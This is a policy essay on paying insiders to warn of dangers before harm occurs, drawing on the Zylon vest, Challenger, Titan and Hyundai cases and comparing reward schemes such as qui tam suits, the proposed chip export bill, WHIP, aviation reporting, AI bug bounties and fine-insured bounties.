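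Suppose that developing a valley is worth $100 million, while preserving it is equally likely to be worth $20 million or $160 million. Preservation is worth $90 million on average, so development looks slightly better. But if a year of research costing $10 million would reveal which preservation value is correct, the owner could wait, then develop the valley if preserving it is worth only $20 million and preserve it otherwise. The average result would be $130 million, or $120 million after paying for the research, which is $20 million better than developing at once. This extra value from keeping a choice open is called option value, and it exists even if the owner does not dislike risk.

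An uncertain warning can justify a pause for the same reason. Suppose an engineer reports a flaw that could let outsiders steal a dangerous AI model. The developer could restart the model after a pause, but could not recover every copy if it were stolen. Officials think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineer is right, but if she is, they expect a theft that causes $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is therefore $1 billion. If a month's pause would cost $300 million and give the developer time to find and fix any flaw, the pause is worthwhile even though the report is probably wrong.

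A qui tam suit is a poor way to decide whether to pause an AI system for a month. Before a court orders a company to pay, the government or the relator has to prove a violation, and the case may spend two years under seal while the government gathers evidence. That caution is reasonable before taking a company's money, but it could be disastrous when deciding on a pause.

Option value does not justify every pause. If the engineer had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, the expected harm would be $100 million, less than the cost of stopping. A pause can also do irreversible harm, for example if doctors were using the model to treat patients who could not wait. Officials might then restrict access to the model or send inspectors while doctors continued to use it.

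## What insiders' warnings achieved before physical disasters

Officials can order a pause only if a warning reaches them and they have the power to act on it. Four cases show whom employees' warnings have reached. Aaron Westrick sued over bulletproof vests made of Zylon, a fiber that weakened in ordinary heat. Roger Boisjoly, a rocket engineer, opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. David Lochridge, a submersible pilot, reported defects in the Titan five years before another version of it imploded on a dive to the Titanic wreck. Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer, told the US auto-safety regulator about engines that could catch fire.

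| Case | Danger known inside | Insider's warning | Authority informed | Harm | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zylon vests | 2001 | 2004, by lawsuit | 2004 | Weakened vests in use, allegedly from at least 2001 | Settlements in March and July 2018 |
| Challenger | 1970s, from early tests | January 27, 1986 | The same day, but not the officials who made the final decision | January 28, 1986 | Suit dismissed in September 1988 |
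| Titan | January 2018 | January 18, 2018 | February 6, 2018, but not the agency that oversees vessels | June 18, 2023 | No civil penalty, because the company had closed |
| Hyundai and Kia engines | By 2016 | 2016 | 2016 | Engines that seized and caught fire | Penalties in November 2020, award in November 2021 |

A larger reward could have helped only if someone who knew of the danger kept quiet, or gave up, for lack of money.

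### A weak fiber that two companies knew about

The Japanese company Toyobo was the only manufacturer of the fiber Zylon. Second Chance Body Armor, then a leading American maker of bulletproof vests, used Zylon in vests that the federal government helped buy for police officers. Toyobo told Second Chance in 2001 that Zylon might degrade, according to *Highly Contested Defective Bullet Proof Vest Case Ends in Victory for Whistleblower* (2018), a statement by Westrick's lawyers, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. The U.S. Department of Justice later alleged that Toyobo had known since at least 2001 that Zylon degraded quickly in normal heat and humidity, which made the vests unfit for use. It also alleged that Toyobo published misleading data that understated the problem and kept marketing Zylon for vests.

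An officer cannot easily tell a weak vest from a sound one, and may find out only when someone shoots at him. Second Chance recalled some of its Zylon vests in late 2003, at least two years after Toyobo's message.

Westrick, a law enforcement officer who had worked for Second Chance, filed his qui tam suit in 2004, so it cannot have caused that recall. The government intervened in 2005. The alleged misconduct ended that year, but the dates alone do not show that the suit ended it. The case was still in court in September 2015, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued an opinion in *U.S. ex rel. Westrick v. Second Chance Body Armor*. Toyobo settled this case and a separate government suit for $66 million in March 2018. Westrick received $5,775,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

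Richard Davis, the founder of Second Chance, settled four months later. He gave up his interest in $1.2 million that the government had already frozen and paid another $125,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Second Chance Body Armor President Settles False Claims Act Case* (2018) explains that the settlement amount was based on his ability to pay.

A reward had a better chance of preventing harm in this case than in the other three. Employees could have told the government about the vests in 2001, and the False Claims Act already promised a share of the recovery to anyone who sued. But that share was uncertain and a long way off. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $5.8 million paid after fourteen years is worth about $2.9 million on the day of filing. If the relator has a one-in-three chance of winning, it is worth less than $1 million. A guaranteed payment of $1 million, paid as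 soon as a government laboratory confirmed that the vests were weak, would have been worth slightly more to an employee and cost the government far less. Paying sooner might therefore have done more to prevent harm than paying a larger percentage.

### A warning that stopped inside NASA

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's solid rocket motors under an exclusive contract with NASA. Seals in the joints between each motor's segments kept hot gas from escaping. *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc* (Winder, 1988), the ruling on Boisjoly's later lawsuits, describes how long both organizations had known about problems with these joints. Tests in the 1970s showed that the joints did not work as the designers had predicted, and Thiokol shared the results with NASA. In 1980 a NASA-appointed committee also raised concerns, and NASA replied that the safety factors were adequate. Thiokol also reported signs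 of leaks in motors that came back from successful flights.

On January 27, 1986, Boisjoly and other Thiokol engineers warned that freezing weather could prevent the seals from working at the next day's launch. Thiokol's managers at first recommended waiting for warmer weather. They changed their minds under pressure from NASA, although the engineers kept objecting. Challenger exploded shortly after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

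The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who heard the engineers' concerns did not pass them on to their superiors. The commission concluded that if the people who made the final decision had known all the facts, "it is highly unlikely that they would have decided to launch".

Boisjoly spoke up without a reward, and a qui tam suit could only have won money long after the launch. A bounty might in theory have tempted one of the managers to hold out against NASA, but they had strong financial reasons to give in. Boisjoly alleged that they wanted to protect Thiokol's position as the only supplier and its claim to a $75 million bonus, which NASA paid after the accident. The engineers needed a direct line to the officials who would decide on the launch. No bounty could have replaced that line, which would have cost almost nothing to provide.

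Boisjoly filed two suits on the first anniversary of the disaster, Deseret News reported. He sought damages for himself in one and money for the government in the other, which he brought under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department declined to join the False Claims Act suit in June 1987, saying it did not then have a sufficient basis to enter the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Won't Join Thiokol Suit*. Federal judge Winder dismissed both suits in September 1988.

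Boisjoly argued that Thiokol had billed NASA for motors it knew to be defective. Winder rejected this argument because Boisjoly's own complaint said that NASA knew of the defects, and a bill is not fraudulent if the customer knows what it is getting. The claim about the bonus failed for the same reason. Boisjoly also argued that Thiokol had falsely certified the launch as safe. Winder held that the certification was an engineering judgment, which, unlike a statement of fact, could not be true or false. NASA had also pressed for that judgment after hearing the engineers' concerns, so Thiokol had not deceived it.

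This reasoning is sensible as a definition of fraud but awkward for safety. Thiokol told NASA about the leaks, as a responsible contractor should, and the suit failed because it had done so. An engineer who persuades her company to warn its customer may therefore give up her own chance of a bounty. Winder's view of engineering judgments also makes such suits harder to win, because many safety disputes are about whether a known risk is acceptable, and both sides may agree on the facts.

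Boisjoly also said that Thiokol threatened his job and removed him from the accident investigation after he testified. Winder called such conduct undesirable but held that it was not outrageous enough for Boisjoly to recover damages for emotional distress.

### A complaint that never reached the Coast Guard

Lochridge had far more time than Boisjoly. He was the chief pilot and director of marine operations at OceanGate, which planned to take paying customers to the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon fiber hull. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), he submitted an inspection report on January 18, 2018, that listed 26 components needing correction or further attention. The next day he argued with Stockton Rush, the chief executive, for more tests of the hull. OceanGate fired him on January 23.

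Rush expected to dive in the vessel himself. BBC News' *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower* quotes him telling Lochridge at the meeting, "I have no desire to die." He seems to have sincerely underestimated the risk, and the threat of a fine was unlikely to make him more careful when the danger to his own life had not.

On February 6 Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator. He relied on the Seaman's Protection Act, which bars employers from punishing maritime workers for reporting safety problems. On February 26 an OSHA investigator emailed the complaint to a Coast Guard officer who had handled such cases before. Coast Guard investigators later searched the officer's records and concluded that the email had never arrived.

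OSHA did not start its own investigation either. The investigator had a large backlog. In June OceanGate sued Lochridge, claiming among other things that he had given OSHA confidential information. The investigator later called the lawsuit "a big red flag". On December 13, after ten months without progress, Lochridge withdrew his complaint. The following August, OSHA sent the Coast Guard a list of cases that showed this one as settled, and nobody followed up.

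OSHA told the BBC that it had handled the case normally. Its whistleblower program only protects employees from retaliation, it said, and the Coast Guard was responsible for judging whether the vessel was safe. OSHA had no authority to inspect the hull, and the Coast Guard, which had that authority, did not know about the complaint OSHA had received about it. Lochridge told investigators that he had not contacted the Coast Guard himself.

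The Titan imploded on June 18, 2023, killing Rush and the four others on board. In its report of August 4, 2025, the U.S. Coast Guard's board called OSHA's failure to investigate in time and the poor communication between the two agencies a "missed opportunity". The board said early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or abandon its Titanic dives. The Coast Guard has since said that the board wants a new agreement between the agencies on how to handle whistleblowers' complaints.

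The board was right not to claim more than that. Lochridge had inspected the Titan's first hull, which OceanGate took out of service in 2019, and the hull that imploded was the second. An inspection in 2018 would have saved the passengers only if it had changed how the company worked or stopped the dives. The board found that the rules for new types of submersible were weak, but it also listed existing rules that OceanGate appeared to have broken, including one that requires a certificate of inspection for a commercial submersible carrying a paying passenger. Coast Guard officers who knew of the complaint would therefore have had some grounds to act before the Titanic dives.

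A larger percentage bounty would not have helped Lochridge. The board did not recommend civil penalties against OceanGate because the company had closed, so even a 30 percent share would have paid him nothing. Help with his legal costs might have mattered more. By his account, OceanGate asked him to drop the complaint and pay it $10,000, then sued him and his wife, and the couple eventually had "nothing left to give". If someone had paid for his defense, he might have kept the complaint open, although OSHA would still have had to act on it.

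Money might also have prompted a later warning. After a dive in 2022, sensors showed that the second hull was behaving differently under pressure, and the company's dive log recorded a sharp rise in noises from the hull. The board found that seeing the trend didn't require much engineering expertise. It also found that OceanGate used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising concerns. A reward that covered several years' lost pay could have made it easier for an employee to take the dive log to the Coast Guard. A prompt report would have given the Coast Guard almost a year to act before the final dive.

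### Engine defects reported to the right regulator

In 2016 Kim took his evidence directly to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. He told the agency that Hyundai was failing to deal with a design flaw in its Theta II engines, according to NBC Philadelphia's *US Regulators Award Hyundai-Kia Whistleblower $24M in Engine Recall Case*. The flaw could make engines seize and catch fire. Kim's lawyers said that Hyundai and its sister company Kia were hiding it, according to Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021).

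In November 2020 both companies accepted consent orders, which are settlements that a regulator can enforce. NHTSA had concluded that they recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and gave it inaccurate information about the defects. The penalties came to $210 million, of which the companies paid the government $81 million in cash. NHTSA lists its award to Kim as $24.3 million, dated November 5, 2021. This was 30 percent of the cash, the most the law allows. It was the agency's first payment to a whistleblower, and Reuters' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24 million to Hyundai Motor whistleblower* (2021) reports that his lawyers called it the largest in the auto industry worldwide.

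This is the most encouraging of the four cases because car owners got recalls, though it is less certain how much Kim contributed to them. NHTSA credited him with important information for its case against the companies, but a case about late recalls can succeed even if the whistleblower caused none of them. The five years between his report and his award are also a poor measure of how quickly the cars became safer, because a company can recall a car long before it settles a dispute over penalties.

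The award is weak evidence that he came forward for money. NHTSA was still drafting the regulations for its reward program when it paid him, so in 2016 he could not have known how the agency would treat his claim. He may have hoped for a payment anyway.

Kim's reward also depended on the companies' failure to act in time. If he had persuaded Hyundai to recall every dangerous car promptly, there would have been no late recall to penalize and probably no award. The program resembles the False Claims Act in that respect, although NHTSA can pay for information about a safety violation even if nobody has defrauded the government.

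### Warnings that leave little record

These cases are famous partly because things went wrong. After a disaster, investigators search the company's files and usually find that someone had warned about it. Nobody searches the files when a vessel returns safely, so warnings that worked and warnings that were mistaken both get little attention.

One warning at OceanGate did work. In the spring of 2019, its director of engineering refused to approve dives to the Titanic because the first hull was flexing too much, and Rush agreed to more test dives. On May 29, while preparing for one of them, a pilot shone a light into the gap behind the hull's lining and found a crack in the carbon fiber that turned out to be about four feet long. Four people had gone down to 3,760 meters in that hull six weeks earlier. Rush wanted to grind out the crack and dive again within weeks, but the director said the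 hull could not be safely repaired, and the company took it out of service.

The director of engineering and the pilot may have saved several lives without a bounty or a regulator's involvement. The director's refusal mattered because Rush still wanted his approval, but by the 2023 expedition his post was vacant. OceanGate did not tell its customers or any government authority about the crack, and a news report at the time attributed the postponed expedition to problems with the support ship. Few outsiders would have learned of the warning if the second hull had never failed.

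Hindsight also makes an ignored warning look more convincing than it did at the time. Boisjoly alleged that the shuttle's seals had failed on at least 13 earlier flights, all of which had returned safely. The second Titan hull made 13 dives to the wreck before the one that destroyed it, according to the BBC. An investigator might count some of these trips as near misses, but a manager who wanted to continue could treat them as proof that the engineers worried too much. Winder refused to accept that Thiokol or NASA had known that Challenger would explode.

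The record of disasters can make insiders' warnings look more reliable than they were. Suppose companies are running 1,000 risky projects, and 10 of them will end in disaster unless someone steps in. Employees warn about 9 of those 10, and about 300 of the 990 projects that would have been fine. Only 9 of the 309 warnings, or about 3 percent, are about a real disaster. But if officials ignore every warning, investigators will later find that nine out of ten disasters followed a clear warning, which will look like gross negligence.

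That does not justify ignoring the warnings. If inspecting a project costs $100,000, officials could check all 309 warnings for about $31 million, or $3.4 million for each disaster they uncovered. Halting every project that drew a warning would be much harder to defend. At $50 million a halt, that would cost more than $15 billion, or $1.7 billion for each disaster prevented. Officials should usually inspect first and halt only the projects that still look dangerous, unless there is no time for an inspection, as on the night before the Challenger launch.

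Larger rewards could improve these numbers or worsen them. Suppose that a new bounty brings in the one missing warning along with another 300 false alarms, and that officials can check 300 warnings a year. If they choose at random, they would catch about 8.7 of the 10 disasters without the bounty but only 4.9 with it. The investigator who received Lochridge's complaint already had more cases than he could handle, so more complaints could have lengthened the delay. Paying only for warnings that inspectors confirm would discourage some false alarms, but an agency would still need enough inspectors to tell which warnings were true.

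## Paying insiders for warnings before harm occurs

A reward for prevention, unlike a relator's share of a recovery, has to depend on something officials can confirm in time to stop the harm.

An engineer might find that outsiders could steal her company's most dangerous AI model. If nobody has stolen it yet, there is no loss to recover. A legislature that wanted to pay her for the warning would have to decide what she must show, who checks it, how much to pay her and when.

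### What the engineer would have to show

The simplest trigger for a reward is the breach of a safety duty. If the law required developers to store such models so that no single employee could copy them, the engineer would only have to show that her company broke this rule. An inspector could check the servers, and a fine on the company could fund the reward. But legislators can only write rules against dangers they foresee, and a company that follows every rule may still leave its model easy to steal.

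A bounty could also reward evidence that a company concealed test results from officials. The engineer would hand over the internal results and the company's report to officials, who could compare the two without judging how dangerous the model is. However, unless the law also required testing, this bounty could discourage it, because a company that never runs a test has no bad result to hide.

Paying insiders who report a verified hazard would cover dangers that involve no violation of law, which the False Claims Act leaves out. It would also demand the most of officials, who would have to judge how likely and how serious the danger is. And if the company has broken no law, there is no fine to pay the insider from.

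A near miss is easier to prove. If an intruder reached the server that held the model but failed to copy it, the server's logs would show the attempt. But some disasters happen without a near miss first, and an engineer who could earn a bounty only after a near miss would gain nothing by reporting a flaw sooner.

One objection to all preventive rewards is that nobody can prove a prevented disaster would have happened. If the company fixes its servers, the engineer will never know whether anyone would have broken in. An agency can avoid this problem by paying for confirmed flaws. The pilot who found the crack in the Titan's first hull could have shown it to any inspector, although nobody could have said on which dive the hull would fail. The agency still has to decide how much to pay for each flaw.

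### How much to pay, and from what money

Paying insiders a share of the penalty requires no budget, but the award depends on the size of the penalty rather than the danger. The insider also gets nothing if the company fixes the problem before anyone fines it, as would probably have happened to Kim Gwang-ho if Hyundai had acted promptly.

A fixed scale avoids this. The law could promise $100,000 for a confirmed hazard that might kill a few people, $1 million for one that might kill hundreds and $10 million for anything worse. The engineer would know roughly what to expect, and her reward would not depend on whether her company could pay a fine. Officials would only have to place the hazard in a band, though they and the engineer might still disagree about which one.

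A discretionary fund lets officials reward an unusual warning that fits no band, but the engineer cannot rely on it. If she earns $400,000 a year and expects reporting to put her out of work for two years, she stands to lose $800,000. She may not take that risk for a payment that officials can refuse.

### A reward for stopping illegal chip exports

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but breaches can be hard to discover in time. Lawfare describes how a research firm, TechInsights, found that a chip from the Chinese company Huawei appeared to have been made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC then told the American authorities, but by then millions of chips had gone to China, and no fine could recover them.

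The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people who report such exports to the Commerce Department. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026, and it was still pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The bill lapses if the House does not pass it before Congress ends in January 2027. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy research institute, predicts that the program will pay for itself from new penalties.

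The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), as passed by the Senate, would let people report chips that are "about to be exported". The fines also cover attempts and conspiracies. An employee could therefore report a shipment before it leaves and, even if officials stopped it, still receive 10 to 30 percent of the fine they collect. This comes much closer to paying for prevention than the False Claims Act does.

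But she would still be paid only if someone were fined. If her warning led the exporter to cancel the sale before anyone had committed an offense, she would get nothing. The bill lists forfeiture of property among the results the program should reward, but it calculates awards only from fines. An informer might therefore also go unpaid if the tip let officials seize a container of chips but the informer could not help them prove who sent it.

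The bill would give officials 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if it is, to open an investigation, but it sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. The U.S. Senate's earlier *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) allowed 180 days for all but particularly complex investigations and required updates to the whistleblower every 30 days. The Senate replaced the 180 days with a "reasonable amount of time" and the 30 days with 90. Sixty days is much shorter than two years under seal, but chips could be shipped across the Pacific well before the 60 days are over.

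### Paying when prosecutors file charges

In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) began a program that pays whistleblowers earlier than its other programs do. On October 1 the head of its fraud division directed his staff, in Directive 26-12, to design incentives for whistleblowers. On October 20 the Department announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (WHIP), which pays $10,000 to $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges over health care fraud or fraud on certain federal programs. A whistleblower can still claim a larger award later if the case brings in large penalties. By contrast, the Department's 2024 pilot program for reports about corporate crime pays only after a court has ordered the forfeiture of more than $1 million.

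WHIP does not require a loss. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), the official page, lists preventing losses among the program's aims. *Cash At Indictment* (2026), from the law firm Benesch, notes that even a tip about an unsuccessful fraud can qualify. An insider who exposes a plan to overcharge Medicare could in principle receive the same reward whether or not Medicare had paid anything.

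Benesch, which advises companies, objects that the program pays for accusations. A grand jury hears only the government's side before it approves charges, and the informer keeps the money even if a trial jury acquits the defendant. The firm also expects defense lawyers to use the payment to attack the informer's honesty as a witness. But they can make the same attack on a relator who stands to collect $6 million only if the defendant loses, and she has a far larger stake in the verdict than an informer who already has her $30,000. WHIP loses some of this advantage because it also offers the chance of a larger award later.

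The program would be less useful for urgent warnings. Prosecutors may investigate for years before filing charges, and the Department pays nothing while the charges remain under seal, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026). The program's $25 million budget would cover at most 833 awards at the highest rate. Benesch reports that the first payment, of $10,000, went to a YouTube influencer for a video about childcare fraud in Minnesota, although the owner of the daycare in the video had already pleaded guilty.

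### Rewards for car defects, pilots' mistakes and software flaws

In 2015 Congress created the auto-safety program that later paid Kim. Employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers can receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties NHTSA collects, if these exceed $1 million. A carmaker can owe a penalty for hiding a dangerous defect even if no one has been hurt. The program can therefore reward a warning given before harm occurs, but the insider is paid only after the agency collects the penalty.

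Aviation rewards warnings with relief from penalties instead of money. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA then set up a confidential system for reporting such incidents. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes their names and looks for dangers that other crews should know about.

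A pilot who reports her own violation within ten days can avoid a fine or the suspension of her license. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime or an accident, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. The ten-day limit leaves her no reason to wait, whereas a bounty that grows with the fraud rewards delay. But the offer works because the pilot fears a penalty herself. An engineer who discovers that her managers have falsified a safety test has done nothing wrong, so relief from penalties gives her no reason to report it.

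Software companies offer bug bounties, which reward people who report ways to break into a program before criminals can use them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the bounties AI developers offer. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak (a technique for making a model ignore its restrictions) that produces detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Google pays up to $20,000 for the most serious flaws in its most important AI products, and eligible flaws include ways to steal a complete model.

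A bug bounty is the closest existing example of paying for a verified hazard. The company can try the reported attack itself, so it does not have to wait for a victim or prove that anyone broke the law. But the company also decides which reports qualify. OpenAI started its program for harmful behavior by AI agents in July 2025, and by the time of the post it had rewarded six reports. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post's author thinks good defenses are the most likely explanation, but also considers that OpenAI may define qualifying reports narrowly to save money.

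OpenAI also requires the attack to work at least half the time. A jailbreak that worked one time in ten would not qualify, but if each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried it 20 times would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Companies usually exclude their own employees from bug bounties, since an engineer could plant a flaw and have a friend report it. This leaves out the people who can see a falsified test or an unprotected server. The same post mentions a proposal for outside organizations to offer large rewards to anyone who exposes a serious danger that an AI company is hiding. A private sponsor could do this without a new law, but it could not inspect the company or protect the informer's job.

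The table compares these schemes with fine-insured bounties, which would combine large fines with compulsory insurance.

| Scheme | Trigger | Reward | Who checks | When the person benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US auto-safety program | Penalties above $1 million over vehicle safety | 10–30% of the money collected | NHTSA | After the agency collects |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act (proposed) | Fine for an illegal export or an attempt | 10–30% of the fine collected | Commerce Department | After the department collects |
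| WHIP | Criminal charges | $10,000–$30,000, possibly more later | Prosecutors and grand jury | After prosecutors unseal the charges |
| Aviation incident reporting | Report of one's own inadvertent violation | No fine or license suspension | NASA reviews the report; the FAA decides on relief | If the FAA finds a violation |
| AI bug bounties | Reproducible flaw | $250 to $35,000 in the programs described | The AI developer | After the developer confirms the flaw |
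| Fine-insured bounties (proposed) | Proof of a dangerous act | The whole fine | A court | After the judgment |

### Fine-insured bounties

The economist Robin Hanson developed this idea as an alternative to much ordinary policing. The law would set a fine for each offense, and the first person to prove in court who committed it would receive the fine. Everyone would need an insurer that guaranteed payment of their fines. An insurer that expected to pay for a client's offenses would have good reason to watch the client, charge more or require precautions.

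The website Extinction Bounties promotes paying insiders for early warnings about dangerous technologies, including unsafe AI. Under its proposal, a developer would owe a fine that matched the harm its work might do. An engineer, an intern or an insurer's auditor could collect the money by being the first to expose the violation.

The fine depends on a dangerous act, so nobody has to wait for the disaster. Take the earlier developer, whose $100 billion in assets gave it too little reason to spend $3 billion on removing a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in harm. Let *h* be the expected harm and *q* the chance that an informer proves the violation. The expected payment equals the expected harm if the fine is

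*F* = *h*/*q*

In this case *h* is $10 billion. If informers prove half of all such violations, the fine should be $20 billion, which the company can afford. The company's expected fine without the precaution is $10 billion, so taking the precaution saves it $7 billion on average. A fine for taking the risk can therefore deter a company even when a lawsuit after the disaster could not.

But the court would have to estimate the risk. If the judges put it at 0.1 percent when it is 1 percent, the fine falls to $2 billion and the expected payment to $1 billion. The developer would again skip the precaution. Weil's punitive damages raise the same difficulty, although his juries would have a smaller accident to study.

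Legislators could avoid the estimate by fining breaches of a clear rule, such as a ban on training models above a certain size without approval. Extinction Bounties suggests leaving the definition "a little fuzzy", with existing models allowed and more powerful ones probably punishable. A fuzzy definition would undermine the scheme because developers could not tell whether they were obeying the rule, and insurers could not calculate a premium for covering breaches.

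The fine can also be far more than the developer and its insurers could pay. At the value per life used to illustrate Weil's proposal, a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction would call for a fine of $800 billion, even if informers caught every violation.

Insurers that cover fines would pay out long before any disaster, so they could learn which clients were careless earlier than insurers that cover catastrophes. But they would pay only for violations that someone proves, so they would also profit when a client hides its violations well.

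Giving the informer the whole fine is hard to defend. With a $20 billion fine, a false accusation with a one-in-1,000 chance of convincing a court would be worth $20 million on average to the informer. The Treasury could keep most of the fine and pay the informer $10 million, which would still change most people's lives.

Any prevention from this scheme would come mainly from developers' fear of a fine. A developer that went ahead anyway could spend years fighting a $20 billion fine in court. The bounty would not stop it from running the model during that time, so someone would still need the power to order a halt.

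### How many warnings would be real

Even careful reviewers can pass more false warnings than true ones, because grave dangers are rare. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 (2 percent) describe a grave danger. Its reviewers pass 90 percent of the real ones, or 18, and wrongly pass 10 percent of the other 980, or 98. Of the 116 reports that pass, about 16 percent are real.

If *b* is the share of reports that describe a real danger, *s* the share of those that pass and *f* the share of the others that pass, then the proportion of passed reports that are real is

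*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Catching more of the real dangers barely changes this figure. If the reviewers caught all 20, it would rise only to 17 percent. If they still caught 18 but wrongly passed only 1 percent of the others, it would rise to 65 percent. An agency that wants to pay for warnings of real dangers therefore needs reviewers who are good at rejecting false reports, which takes technical knowledge and time.

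Somebody has to read every tip, and the workload can be large. The SEC received 18,000 tips in fiscal 2023 and paid about $600 million to 68 people, according to ABA Journal's *DOJ launches corporate whistleblower awards program*. Not all the unpaid tips were false, since some cases take years and some good tips lead to no large penalty.

A second check helps. Suppose the agency sends inspectors to investigate all 116 reports that passed, and the inspectors are as accurate as the reviewers but make independent mistakes. They would confirm about 16 of the real dangers and 10 of the false ones, so about 62 percent of confirmed reports would be real. The two checks together would miss about 4 of the original 20 real dangers. The second check would add less if the inspectors relied on the same misleading documents as the reviewers, because they would repeat many of the same mistakes.

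### Paying in stages

The agency could split the reward to match these checks. It might pay $20,000 when a report passes the first review and another $1 million when inspectors confirm the danger. An insider with a real warning would then receive $828,000 on average. She would get some money early, when she might need a lawyer or a new job, and the agency would keep most of its budget for confirmed dangers.

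At the same error rates, a person who sent in a baseless report would gain $12,000 on average: $2,000 from the first payment and $10,000 from the small chance of fooling both checks. Many people would lie for $12,000, so the agency would also need a penalty. If it could prove bad faith in one case out of ten, a fine of $120,000 would cancel the average gain.

The chip bill contains two safeguards of this kind. It allows awards only for information submitted under penalty of perjury, and it lets officials stop accepting reports from someone who has sent several that were not credible. The perjury rule is better targeted because it punishes lies, not mistakes. If an engineer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that thieves could copy her company's model, her warning is probably mistaken but still well worth checking. If she sent three such warnings about separate flaws, there would be a 34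 percent chance that all three were mistaken. A ban based on past mistakes could then block a later warning that was correct.

### Hazards that insiders create or save up

Paying engineers to report hazards could tempt them to create hazards, for example by leaving a server unprotected and then reporting it. Denying rewards to everyone who contributed to a hazard would prevent this, but it would also exclude the people who understand the hazard best because they built the system.

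The Justice Department has had to choose between these risks. Its October directive called for incentives that would include people who had taken part in a crime. WHIP is narrower. According to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026), it excludes anyone who "meaningfully participated", with a possible exception for those who were plainly among the least to blame. Aviation's rule makes more sense for AI hazards. A pilot can get relief for reporting an honest mistake, but not for a deliberate violation. Similarly, an engineer could claim a reward for reporting a flaw she had introduced by accident, but would face prosecution if she had planted it.

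Hoarding is harder to stop. An insider may let a small problem grow if worse hazards earn larger rewards, just as a relator may let a fraud grow. Suppose an engineer could earn $1 million for reporting a flaw today, or $2 million in six months, once the company connects the model to more customers. If the law cut the reward by 11 percent, compounded monthly, for the time she knew about the flaw without reporting it, waiting six months would leave her with slightly less than $1 million. Officials would need evidence of when she learned of it, as the SEC does when it reduces an award for delay. An engineer's emails and access records might show this better than a billing clerk's memory.

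### Candor inside safety teams

A safety team depends on people who write down their doubts before they are sure of them. If any of those notes could earn a colleague millions of dollars, the team might stop keeping notes or leave its most skeptical members out of meetings. Extinction Bounties counts this distrust as a benefit, because a company whose employees suspect one another finds it hard to keep a dangerous project secret. That may be true of a company that intends to break the law, but the same suspicion could make mistakes harder to find in a company that is looking for them.

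Lawmakers can limit the damage by paying only after the company has had a chance to act. Under the auto-safety law, employees are generally expected to use their company's reporting system first if it has a proper one, with exceptions such as a reasonable fear of retaliation. Nobody would then earn a bounty for a doubt that the team raised and the managers resolved, so colleagues would have less reason to hide their doubts. Evidence from the False Claims Act is mildly reassuring, since larger expected rewards did not reduce the share of relators who had first reported internally. But that finding only covers whether people complained, and a team could become much less candid even if the number of complaints stayed the same.

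The chip bill is stricter with people who learn of a violation through compliance or internal audit work. They generally cannot receive an award until 120 days after they raise the problem inside the company. WHIP also restricts such staff, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Raises the Stakes*, with exceptions in certain urgent circumstances and, for some staff, after 120 days. These rules protect frank discussion between a company and its auditors, but they also withhold the reward from people whose job is to find problems.

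Copying the chip bill's rule into a law on AI safety would be a mistake. The rule lifts the 120-day wait if the employee reasonably believes that she must report to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm", or that the company is obstructing an investigation. It has no exception for danger to life. If the AI law counted safety testing as compliance work, a tester could claim a reward at once for warning about a large financial loss, but might have to wait four months to claim one for warning that a model could help someone make a weapon.

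### Whether money weakens moral motives

Some insiders would report a danger because it is the right thing to do, and a payment may make them less willing. Law professors Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel tested this in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010) with experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees. They described misconduct at work to the employees and compared their responses to a reward, a legal duty to report, a penalty for silence and protection from retaliation.

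When misconduct outraged people, offering a reward added little and could even lead to less reporting than imposing a duty to report. The size of the payment mattered much more when people did not see the misconduct as a serious wrong. One explanation is that a small payment makes a moral act look like a poorly paid job.

The participants were predicting what they would do, and none of them risked a career. Someone who feels certain in a survey may hesitate when she could lose her income or face her employer's lawyers. The False Claims Act evidence comes from people who did face those risks, and more of them sued when the expected reward rose. But that evidence concerns fraud, and a danger to life is more likely to cause the outrage that makes people report without a reward.

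Both sets of findings are evidence against small payments for warnings about grave dangers. An award of $30,000 is less than a month of the AI engineer's pay, so it would not make up for losing her job, but her colleagues could still say she did it for the money. A legal duty to report, protection from dismissal and a promise to replace several years of lost income would suit her better. The promise would remove her financial reason to stay silent without making her feel that she had sold the warning.

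## How much time recent AI incidents left for a warning

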